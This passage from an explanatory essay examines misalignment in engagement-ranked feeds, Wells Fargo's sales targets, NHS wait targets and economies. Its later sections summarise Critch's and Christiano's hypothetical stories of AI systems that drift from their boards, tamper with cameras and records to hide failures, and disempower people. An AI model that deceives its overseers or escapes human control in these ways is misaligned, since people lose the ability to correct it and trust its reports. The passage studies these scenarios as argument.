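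Shah was less sure that such changes would help. People might judge that they should see less "unvirtuous fun", then find the feed so dull that they stopped using it. Or a company might collect too few judgments, and software trained on them might strongly recommend something terrible that was unlike any of its training examples.

Shah was also unimpressed by a podcast interview with Tristan Harris, a prominent critic of technology companies. The host pointed out that WhatsApp has no recommender system or advertising and still has bad outcomes, which suggests that something else is to blame. Harris agreed that WhatsApp was terrible but treated this as support for his argument. Shah also did not want to defer to experts who considered recommenders a problem, since he suspected that they had taken up the subject because of the bad arguments.

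Shah wrote that nobody knew whether feeds were a major problem, and that on questions this complicated even medium-quality data should outweigh a plausible theory. Much better data began to appear in 2023.

### What people say they want to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, tested Twitter's ranking with 806 users recruited in the United States in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about every tweet, including whether the user wanted to see more like it.

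The table gives the difference between ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary. If the tweets' anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean that the average ranked tweet scored higher than about 68% of chronological ones.

| | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
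| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24 standard deviations) and made readers feel worse about the other side (by 0.17). But they made readers slightly happier (by 0.12).

These results support the claim that engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted in political tweets, which is narrower than the claim critics usually make. Users wanted the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed, although in Twitter's own tests people had spent more time on the site with the ranking. Over all tweets, the ranking did slightly better than chronological order.

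The stricter version of the process reading also requires that a ranker with better predictions would do at least as much damage. Milli and colleagues' study can't establish this because it compared two ways of choosing tweets, not two rankers that differed in accuracy.

Milli and colleagues also tried a third feed, made up of the ten tweets each user most wanted out of the twenty or so that user had rated. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A feed could therefore give users what they say they want and still be bad for relations between political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets without such attacks, hostility fell sharply.

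The study had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so it couldn't show what people would have picked from the whole of Twitter. Its participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They answered questions about every tweet, while people using a real feed skip many.

Epstein and colleagues found that X's feed clashed with its users' values. The feed tended to favor posts that expressed values such as stimulation and hedonism over posts about caring or concern for everyone. This clash is weaker evidence of harm than a user's statement that she doesn't want a post, because people don't always want to see posts about what they value most. A nurse who cares deeply about others may prefer videos of motorcycle stunts after a long shift.

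### Switching the ranking off

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. According to Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December.

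People with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Yet their political attitudes barely changed. The estimated effects on affective polarization, which is hostility toward the opposing party and its supporters, were below 0.03 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

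This is strong evidence that switching to a chronological feed for a few months would not make people less polarized. Removing the ranking also exposed users to more untrustworthy content, so the ranking had been protecting them in that respect.

The chronological-feed experiment is weaker evidence that ranking has no political effects. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* argues that a chronological feed is a poor standard of comparison. A chronological feed of only friends' original posts would probably work very differently. The article adds that short-term changes to a product generally don't affect survey answers about stable attitudes. If so, the experiment might have found no effect even if years of ranked feeds had changed people's views.

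### Switching the ranking on

Ranking may also change people in ways that last after they switch it off. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this with 4,965 active X users in the United States, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). They randomly assigned participants to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Because about a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the ranking as well as stopping.

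The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Switching the ranking on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first two effects of turning on the ranking were statistically significant. For example, about 25% of people who started using the ranked feed called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The changes seemed to occur mostly among Republicans and independents.

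Gauthier and colleagues think this happened partly because the ranking led people to follow new accounts, especially those of conservative activists. Posts from these accounts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who had tried the ranking had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who hadn't. People who later switched the ranking off would still follow the same accounts, which could explain why switching it off had so little effect on both X and Meta's platforms.

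This explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on their assigned feed.

Even if the explanation is right, a change in political opinion isn't automatically a harm. Calling it one requires deciding whose interests count and what would serve them. Someone who wants the public to be well informed might be more troubled that posts from news organizations made up about 27% of the chronological feeds but only 11% of the ranked ones, though this doesn't prove that people learned less news.

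It is also unclear how much of the political effect comes from optimizing engagement. Posts chosen by X's ranking had nearly five times as many likes on average as those in the chronological feed, so the ranking clearly favored engaging content. But Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects may depend on the platform owner's preferences. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company. Without a comparison between rankers with different objectives, nobody can separate the effect of optimizing engagement from those of X's other choices.

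### Moving the hostile posts

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) varied only how much partisan animosity people saw in their X feeds. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that used a language model to find political posts expressing at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. After three days without changes, the extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to other people's feeds for a week. Control groups kept their original feeds.

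In the 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 points colder than theirs. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports changes of about two points in the published version as well. Piccardi and colleagues say each change equals roughly three years of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States.

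Both estimates are uncertain, since the true effects could plausibly be as small as about 0.2 degrees. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the posts people see can affect how they feel about political opponents, at least for a week. Most participants hadn't noticed any change in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

The experiment didn't test whether pursuing engagement makes feeds more hostile. Milli and colleagues provide evidence that it does, since the tweets Twitter's ranking chose were more hostile than the chronological ones. Together, the two studies don't establish that engagement ranking polarizes people, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on affective polarization when they tested X's ranking as a whole. They suggest that such feelings may be too rigid to change much in a short time, although they acknowledge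 that Piccardi and colleagues did change them.

In Piccardi's experiment, hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, but political posts as a group got more engagement than nonpolitical ones. A ranker that optimizes engagement might therefore promote hostility just by showing people more politics.

Moving the hostile posts down had no statistically significant effect on how much people used X. This fits the theoretical result that a platform can sometimes serve its users much better while losing little engagement. But it doesn't prove that the company would lose nothing. People shown fewer hostile posts visited X 1.49 times a day, compared with 1.53 in the control group. A difference this small could easily be due to chance in a study of this size, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about a real drop of 2 or 3%. When Facebook demoted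 posts that users considered "bad for the world", people did open the app less often.

### Wellbeing, and leaving the platform

Feeds can affect people's mood while they are scrolling. In Piccardi's experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale and their sadness about 4 points lower. People who saw more hostile posts reported increases of about the same size. But these effects appeared only in short surveys inside the feed. There were no significant differences in how people later said they had felt while using social media during the week.

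Gauthier and colleagues found that switching the ranking on or off had no significant effect on wellbeing after seven weeks. There is good evidence that ranking can briefly make people angrier, but these experiments give little reason to think it makes the average adult less happy over several weeks.

Experiments in which people leave a platform give slightly different results. Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for about a month in 2018, and the participants' wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Asimovic and colleagues ran a one-week version in Bosnia and Herzegovina and estimated a larger gain of 0.18 standard deviations, but this could be due to chance. People who left Facebook there also came to think less well of other ethnic groups.

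The political effects of the 2018 experiment are often overstated. Allcott and colleagues found that leaving Facebook reduced an overall measure of political polarization by 0.16 standard deviations. But the measure included a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and leaving Facebook naturally changes what news people see. Without that question, the effect is about half as large and no longer statistically significant. The researchers found no significant effect on affective polarization.

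Even the gain in wellbeing doesn't show that engagement ranking makes people unhappy. Facebook could lower wellbeing because people compare themselves with their friends, or because it takes time they would otherwise have spent outdoors, and a chronological feed would fix neither problem. WhatsApp is also evidence against blaming recommenders for all online harms, since harms occur there in chats that aren't ranked for engagement.

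Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. If a feed makes one user in a hundred much worse off and has no effect on anyone else, an experiment with a few thousand participants may well miss it. The experiments on X also provide little evidence about children, because Milli's and Piccardi's teams recruited only adults and Gauthier's participants were about 50 years old on average. Kaley, the plaintiff in Los Angeles, said she had become addicted as a child.

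### Effects beyond one person's feed

Most of these experiments change the feeds of only a few thousand people. Participants' friends still see the old feed and write posts for others who see it. Changing the formula for a whole platform could have much larger effects, because it would also change what people have reason to write.

In 2018, Facebook adopted a "meaningful social interactions" formula for ranking posts, which favored reshares and spread divisive posts. This is good evidence that the formula did not match the company's stated aim. It is much weaker evidence of whether users became more hostile or less happy, because the change affected everyone and left no similar group for comparison.

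In a companion to the 2020 experiments, researchers removed reshared posts, which Facebook's formula had favored, from some users' feeds. These users saw less political content and less content from untrustworthy sources, but they didn't become measurably less polarized, and they knew slightly less about the news.

Small effects on individuals could still add up. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 standard deviations between 1978 and 2020. The 2020 experiments measured attitudes after only about six weeks on average, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. If the effect were twenty times as large when people and their friends were all exposed for years, it would account for 0.6 standard deviations, more than half of the rise.

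Other evidence makes such a large contribution unlikely. Polarization was rising in the United States long before social media existed. Boxell and colleagues found that polarization grew most between 1996 and 2012 among the groups least likely to use the internet. They also found no consistent trend across other countries, although people there use social media too. Ranked feeds may have contributed to rising hostility in American politics, but they probably aren't its main cause.

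Milli and colleagues point out that ranking may also affect the chronological feeds that researchers use as a baseline. If writers produce more insulting posts because the ranking rewards them, those posts will appear in chronological feeds too. An experiment comparing the two feeds would then miss part of the damage, because the ranking would have made both worse.

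## Metrics-driven organizations and markets

Staff respond to sales goals much as writers respond to a ranking formula, and companies sometimes leave better records of the results than platforms do. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is an unusually full record. The American bank's independent directors published it after a scandal over fake accounts. The law firm they hired held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

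### What Wells Fargo counted

The bank's retail division, the Community Bank, judged its branches largely by how many checking accounts, savings accounts, credit cards and other products they sold. Its leaders kept raising the sales goals and often expected only half the regions to meet them. Managers received daily rankings, and bonuses and promotions depended partly on sales. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 for the quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

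Many bankers sold customers accounts they didn't need, and some opened accounts without asking. One branch manager had a husband with 21 accounts and a teenage daughter with 24.

The division tried to check quality, but some staff faked the measures it used. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers put money into, and from 2010 district managers could lose part of their bonus if this share fell below 85%. Some bankers said such thresholds led them to move customers' money between accounts so that new ones would look used. Consultants found 1,534,280 accounts that may have received money this way. The bank also surveyed customers, and one branch manager falsified phone numbers to keep it from reaching people who might give a low score.

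In 2016 Wells Fargo agreed to pay regulators $185 million. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*, employees had opened as many as 2.1 million accounts that customers never authorized.

| | Before | At its worst | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| New accounts that customers funded | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% (2016) |
| Allegations of sales misconduct in a quarter | 288 (mid-2007) | 1,469 (late 2013) | 958 (early 2016) |
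| Staff fired or resigning over it in a quarter | 61 (mid-2007) | 447 (late 2013) | 162 (early 2016) |

The allegations peaked in the quarter when a newspaper broke the story, so increased reporting may explain part of the rise. The funding figures don't have this problem and, if anything, understate the decline, because faked deposits made the share look higher. The directors were investigating their own company, which is a bigger reason for caution. They put most of the blame on the division's leaders, and its head, Carrie Tolstedt, declined on her lawyers' advice to be interviewed.

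In the 1,341 personnel cases that the lawyers read, employees often mentioned pressure from managers but rarely mentioned bonuses, so the economists' model of a teacher with a bonus fits only if the reward includes keeping one's job. Regional managers explained why the pressure kept growing. Suppose a branch sells 1,000 accounts in a year, 800 that customers want and 200 that they don't. If its goal rises by 10% a year and demand stays at 800, it has to sell 300 unwanted accounts the next year and 410 the year after.

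Unwanted accounts cost the bank money and barely raised the average number of products per customer, a figure it reported to investors. Leaving out every account that customers never funded would have lowered this average by at most 0.02, for example from 6.16 to 6.14. Senior leaders knew that many accounts were worthless but worried that stricter standards would also reduce useful sales. Witnesses recalled that the division's head of planning thought it acceptable to sell ten bad accounts to get one good one.

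If the objective was the number of products sold, the process was misaligned even in the stricter sense, because branches that pursued that objective better would have done at least as much damage. If the objective was long-term profit, the bank was also failing to achieve it.

### A distorted measure that saved lives

A target can do good even when staff game it. England's National Health Service expects hospitals to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The required share was originally 98% and fell to 95% in 2010. Hospitals clearly worked to the deadline, since far more patients left just before four hours than just after.

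In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), the economists Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used this bunching to estimate what would have happened without the target. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, as doctors treated patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital wards, at considerable cost. Yet mortality fell by 14%, and the economists think the shorter waits were probably the reason.

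The estimate depends on assumptions about how long patients would otherwise have waited, which nobody can observe. If it is roughly right, pursuing the measure improved patients' health even though the measure differed from health and staff gamed it, so this isn't an objective mismatch. The faked deposits at Wells Fargo therefore don't by themselves prove a mismatch. Better evidence is that customers made less use of what the bank sold them as the goals became harder to reach.

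### Whether a bank is an agent

On the motivational view, Wells Fargo can be misaligned only if it has goals. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group Agency* (2011), give three conditions for being an agent, which apply equally to people, robots and groups:

- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be.
- It can process both and act on them to change its surroundings.

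An agent's attitudes also have to be reasonably consistent, which is hard for a group that votes. Suppose three executives agree that they should keep the sales goals only if the goals produce useful accounts and those accounts are worth the unwanted ones.

| | Do the goals produce useful accounts? | Are these worth the unwanted ones? | Keep the goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First executive | Yes | Yes | Yes |
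| Second executive | Yes | No | No |
| Third executive | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for keeping the goals, but a majority also votes to drop the goals. The group can avoid contradicting itself by voting only on the reasons and accepting what follows from them, but then it keeps goals that two of its three members oppose. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes can differ from its members', so asking the staff what they want doesn't always reveal what the organization wants.

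Wells Fargo meets the three conditions for agency fairly well. It recorded sales and misconduct, adopted plans for how much to sell, and hired, paid and fired people to carry them out. It was less consistent, because its personnel staff had a lot of information about misconduct but no way of combining it. The board learned only from the 2016 settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 people for sales violations. But people also fail to put together what they know, so this suggests that the bank was a muddled agent rather than that it wasn't an agent.

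The retail division is a clearer case. It had its own risk and personnel staff, and the company told its leaders to run their business "like you own it." They kept the goals even after regional managers complained that these produced accounts nobody used. The directors also found that Tolstedt and her risk officer withheld the number of firings from the board. Felix, who ranks posts for a bonus, would behave similarly, but Ruth, who only applies a formula, wouldn't.

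If the division was an agent, it was literally misaligned with its customers, because it kept trying to raise sales after learning that many of them didn't want the products. Someone who doubts that groups can have goals can say the same of Tolstedt and her colleagues. The bank as a whole is harder to judge. In September 2016 it announced that it would end the sales goals, and it later based bonuses on customer service to fix what the directors called "misaligned compensation incentives", using the word as economists do. An organization that wanted to serve its customers would have made these changes when it learned that customers weren't using the accounts. Wells Fargo made them only after regulators fined it, and a fine would probably have changed Felix's behavior too.

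### What a market lacks

Investors had encouraged the bank's approach, praising its ability to sell several products to each customer, according to Lincoln Daily News' *'Best banker in America'* (2017). The average had reached almost six products per customer, according to House Committee on Financial Services staff. Describing this as the stock market wanting the bank to sell too much may be misleading.

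But a market doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions. Prices carry information, which is a little like representing how things are, but nothing in a market represents a goal of the market as a whole. Someone buying the bank's shares wants a low price and someone selling them wants a high one, and they can trade without a shared aim. A market also has no procedure for reviewing its results and changing course. The bank's leaders could abolish its sales goals, but investors could stop rewarding such goals only one by one, or by creating an organization to decide for them, which would then be the agent.

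On the motivational view, a firm can literally be misaligned with the public, but a market can't, however much harm it does. On the process view, a market can be misaligned if it keeps returning to results that damage some target.

### Processes that outlast the people in them

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term RAAPs for processes that keep going whoever carries out the steps. Critch compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that it may be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who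 contributed to the idea, explained, writing as tkgilbert, that roles such as producer and consumer explain these processes better than particular firms do.

Wells Fargo fits this description only partly. In the year to October 2012, staff turnover in the division reached 41%, and the bank was firing about 1% of the division's workers each year for sales misconduct. New employees faced the same goals, and misconduct kept rising. But individuals also mattered. Shelley Freeman, a regional manager whom witnesses described as especially aggressive, moved from Los Angeles to Florida in 2009. The share of new accounts that customers funded then rose above the division's average in Los Angeles, and by September 2012 it had dropped to about 71% in Florida, compared with 77% for the division.

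Critch's main example is a story about a future in which companies begin using AI software that can do most of a manager's job, and those that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until they form a "production web" that no longer needs human workers or customers. Regulators can't keep up, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive, such as drinking water and oxygen. The story ends the same way if software replaces engineers before managers, or if banks automate instead of being bypassed, because companies still gain a competitive advantage by automating.

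Critch thinks one can blame the many companies and machines that each contributed a little, or the competitive pressure that kept the process moving in the same direction. The explanations are compatible, but the first suggests giving each participant better preferences and the second suggests reducing the pressure. He advises against treating the process as an agent because he thinks the confusion would outweigh the benefit.

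The restaurant comparison is partly misleading because the walkers return to the group to get a meal they all want, while nobody in the production web wants to run out of oxygen. The web keeps going because a company that drops out loses business, so an agreement to pursue a better outcome would work only if everyone could also trust one another to stick to it.

### Whether the machines or the web went wrong

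Paul Christiano, who defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, objected that the story didn't explain why the companies stopped serving their owners. He argued that an AI manager aligned with its shareholders could compete as hard as any other and then give them the proceeds, and that it would warn the board before people ran out of food or air. He concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary way.

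Critch replied that they might be only slightly misaligned at first. Suppose an AI manager regularly checks its decisions with the board. The checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip them, as competing boards have done. Every board would prefer that they all keep the checks, but they can't reach an agreement. The AI follows its instructions, yet it makes more and more compromises that the board regrets. Critch sees alignment as a matter of degree and thinks the main failure here is in bargaining.

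Christiano considered this AI a central example of misalignment, because it keeps the board happy with each decision while drifting away from what the board really wants. He also thought Critch overestimated the competitive pressure. An investor who reinvests 95% of their income while everyone else reinvests 99% will lose no more than about half of their share of the economy as it grows 10,000-fold, so people could spend a lot on their own needs without quickly losing out to those who care only about growth. Critch answered that small advantages add up, and that people who want more influence may find it easiest to copy or invest in whoever ignores human values.

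Soon afterward, Christiano published his own story about outer misalignment. In it, engineers train AI systems to run factories, manage investments and defend cities in ways that people will approve of in hindsight. The systems end up tampering with cameras and records so that everything looks fine. Critch asked whether "outer misaligned" described each machine or the whole collection, and wanted a reason to apply the term to at least one particular machine.

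Christiano said every machine in the story was misaligned, because each did things it could easily tell its operators wouldn't want. For example, the machines that built the sensor networks deliberately left weaknesses for attackers who would keep up the appearance of safety. No machine was trying to help people and failing because of how it interacted with the others.

The disagreement is partly about what would happen if every machine tried to help its own user. Christiano expects that this would prevent the disaster in Critch's story, though not every danger from AI. Critch thinks the disaster could still happen even with such machines if their users couldn't agree to slow down. When pressed to use the language of alignment, he wrote that "the production web overall is misaligned with human culture" even though each part suits the people around it well enough for them to keep it running.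 This applies the process reading to an entire economy, since Critch doesn't claim that the web has motives. Neither story is evidence that this will happen, but both are specific enough to show that a whole can be misaligned in one sense while its parts are aligned in another.

### What has kept societies aligned

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes economies, cultures and states as aligned when they serve human interests. It argues that this alignment has been stable only because these systems need people. Companies need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill almost all of these roles more cheaply, the systems could keep running while serving people less and less, even if no AI tries to seize power.

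Culture is the least obvious case. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is mostly critical, accepts that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. A culture that taught its members to starve would have lost the people it depended on, but it could last longer if machines did their work.

A defender of the paper also pointed out that bureaucracies can do only what their staff are willing to do. At Wells Fargo, for example, a banker could refuse to open a fake account, and regional managers could argue with their superiors. Software that opened accounts automatically might do neither.

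On the motivational view, a state might be literally misaligned, because it may well meet List and Pettit's conditions, but an economy or a culture can't be. Even the stricter process reading is hard to apply to culture, since it is unclear what measure a culture keeps pushing up. Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" in a sense closer to Yudkowsky's, to mean whether a system produces good outcomes. Their usage makes sense on those terms, but it doesn't describe a system's motives.

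### Whether people would notice in time

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that the most convincing versions of the danger depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of people in control. Company owners would still receive profits after wages disappeared, and governments could tax any income that went to AI systems. The process would also be slow enough for people, with help from AI, to respond as problems appeared.

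Kulveit replied that people can own something on paper without controlling it. Property depends on a state to enforce it, and Britain still collects taxes in the name of a king who has almost no say in how they are spent. A commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power unnoticed. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and later kings gave up power partly to avoid the same fate. The comparison supports the claim that people can keep formal power without real control, but it is poor evidence that this happens without an open struggle.

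Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes the scenario more generally for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would slow it down, such as people noticing what is happening, resisting and changing course. Jedlička adds that people act on their interpretation of events, which can change the events. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Fear of losing control to AI could similarly provoke a political conflict long before AI could take control.

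Wells Fargo's history partly supports this criticism. People inside the bank noticed the problem early. An internal investigator counted 63 cases of sales manipulation in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Lincoln Daily News reports that the investigators recommended ending the sales goals in 2004, but nobody acted on the recommendation. That same year, Tolstedt herself wrote that a bank that rewarded its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble." The goals lasted until 2016, after newspapers had exposed the fake accounts, the Los Angeles city attorney had sued and regulators had stepped in.

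People corrected the bad metric, but it took twelve years and pressure from outside the bank. The figures had begun to improve in 2013, when the division slowed the growth of its goals, so internal criticism may also have helped. An economy has fewer outsiders who could step in. If its regulators depended on the same AI systems as the companies, noticing the problem might not be enough to correct it.

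### Whose interests an economy should serve

Another objection is that a society has no single target. Savers want high interest rates and borrowers want low ones, so an economy can't satisfy both. As with a feed, it makes little sense to call an economy misaligned without saying whose goals it is misaligned with.

This objection is much weaker when the outcome is extreme. Almost everyone wants to survive, so an economy that used up the oxygen would be misaligned with savers and borrowers alike. But someone making a milder claim, for instance that the economy produces too much advertising, has to say who is worse off and why their interests should count for more.

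Kulveit raised the same question about AI in government. If officials' AI systems are aligned with the state as an institution, he thinks the officials may end up approving decisions they no longer control. If the systems are aligned with a particular president, the country could become a personal dictatorship, which he expects both the state and its citizens to fight.
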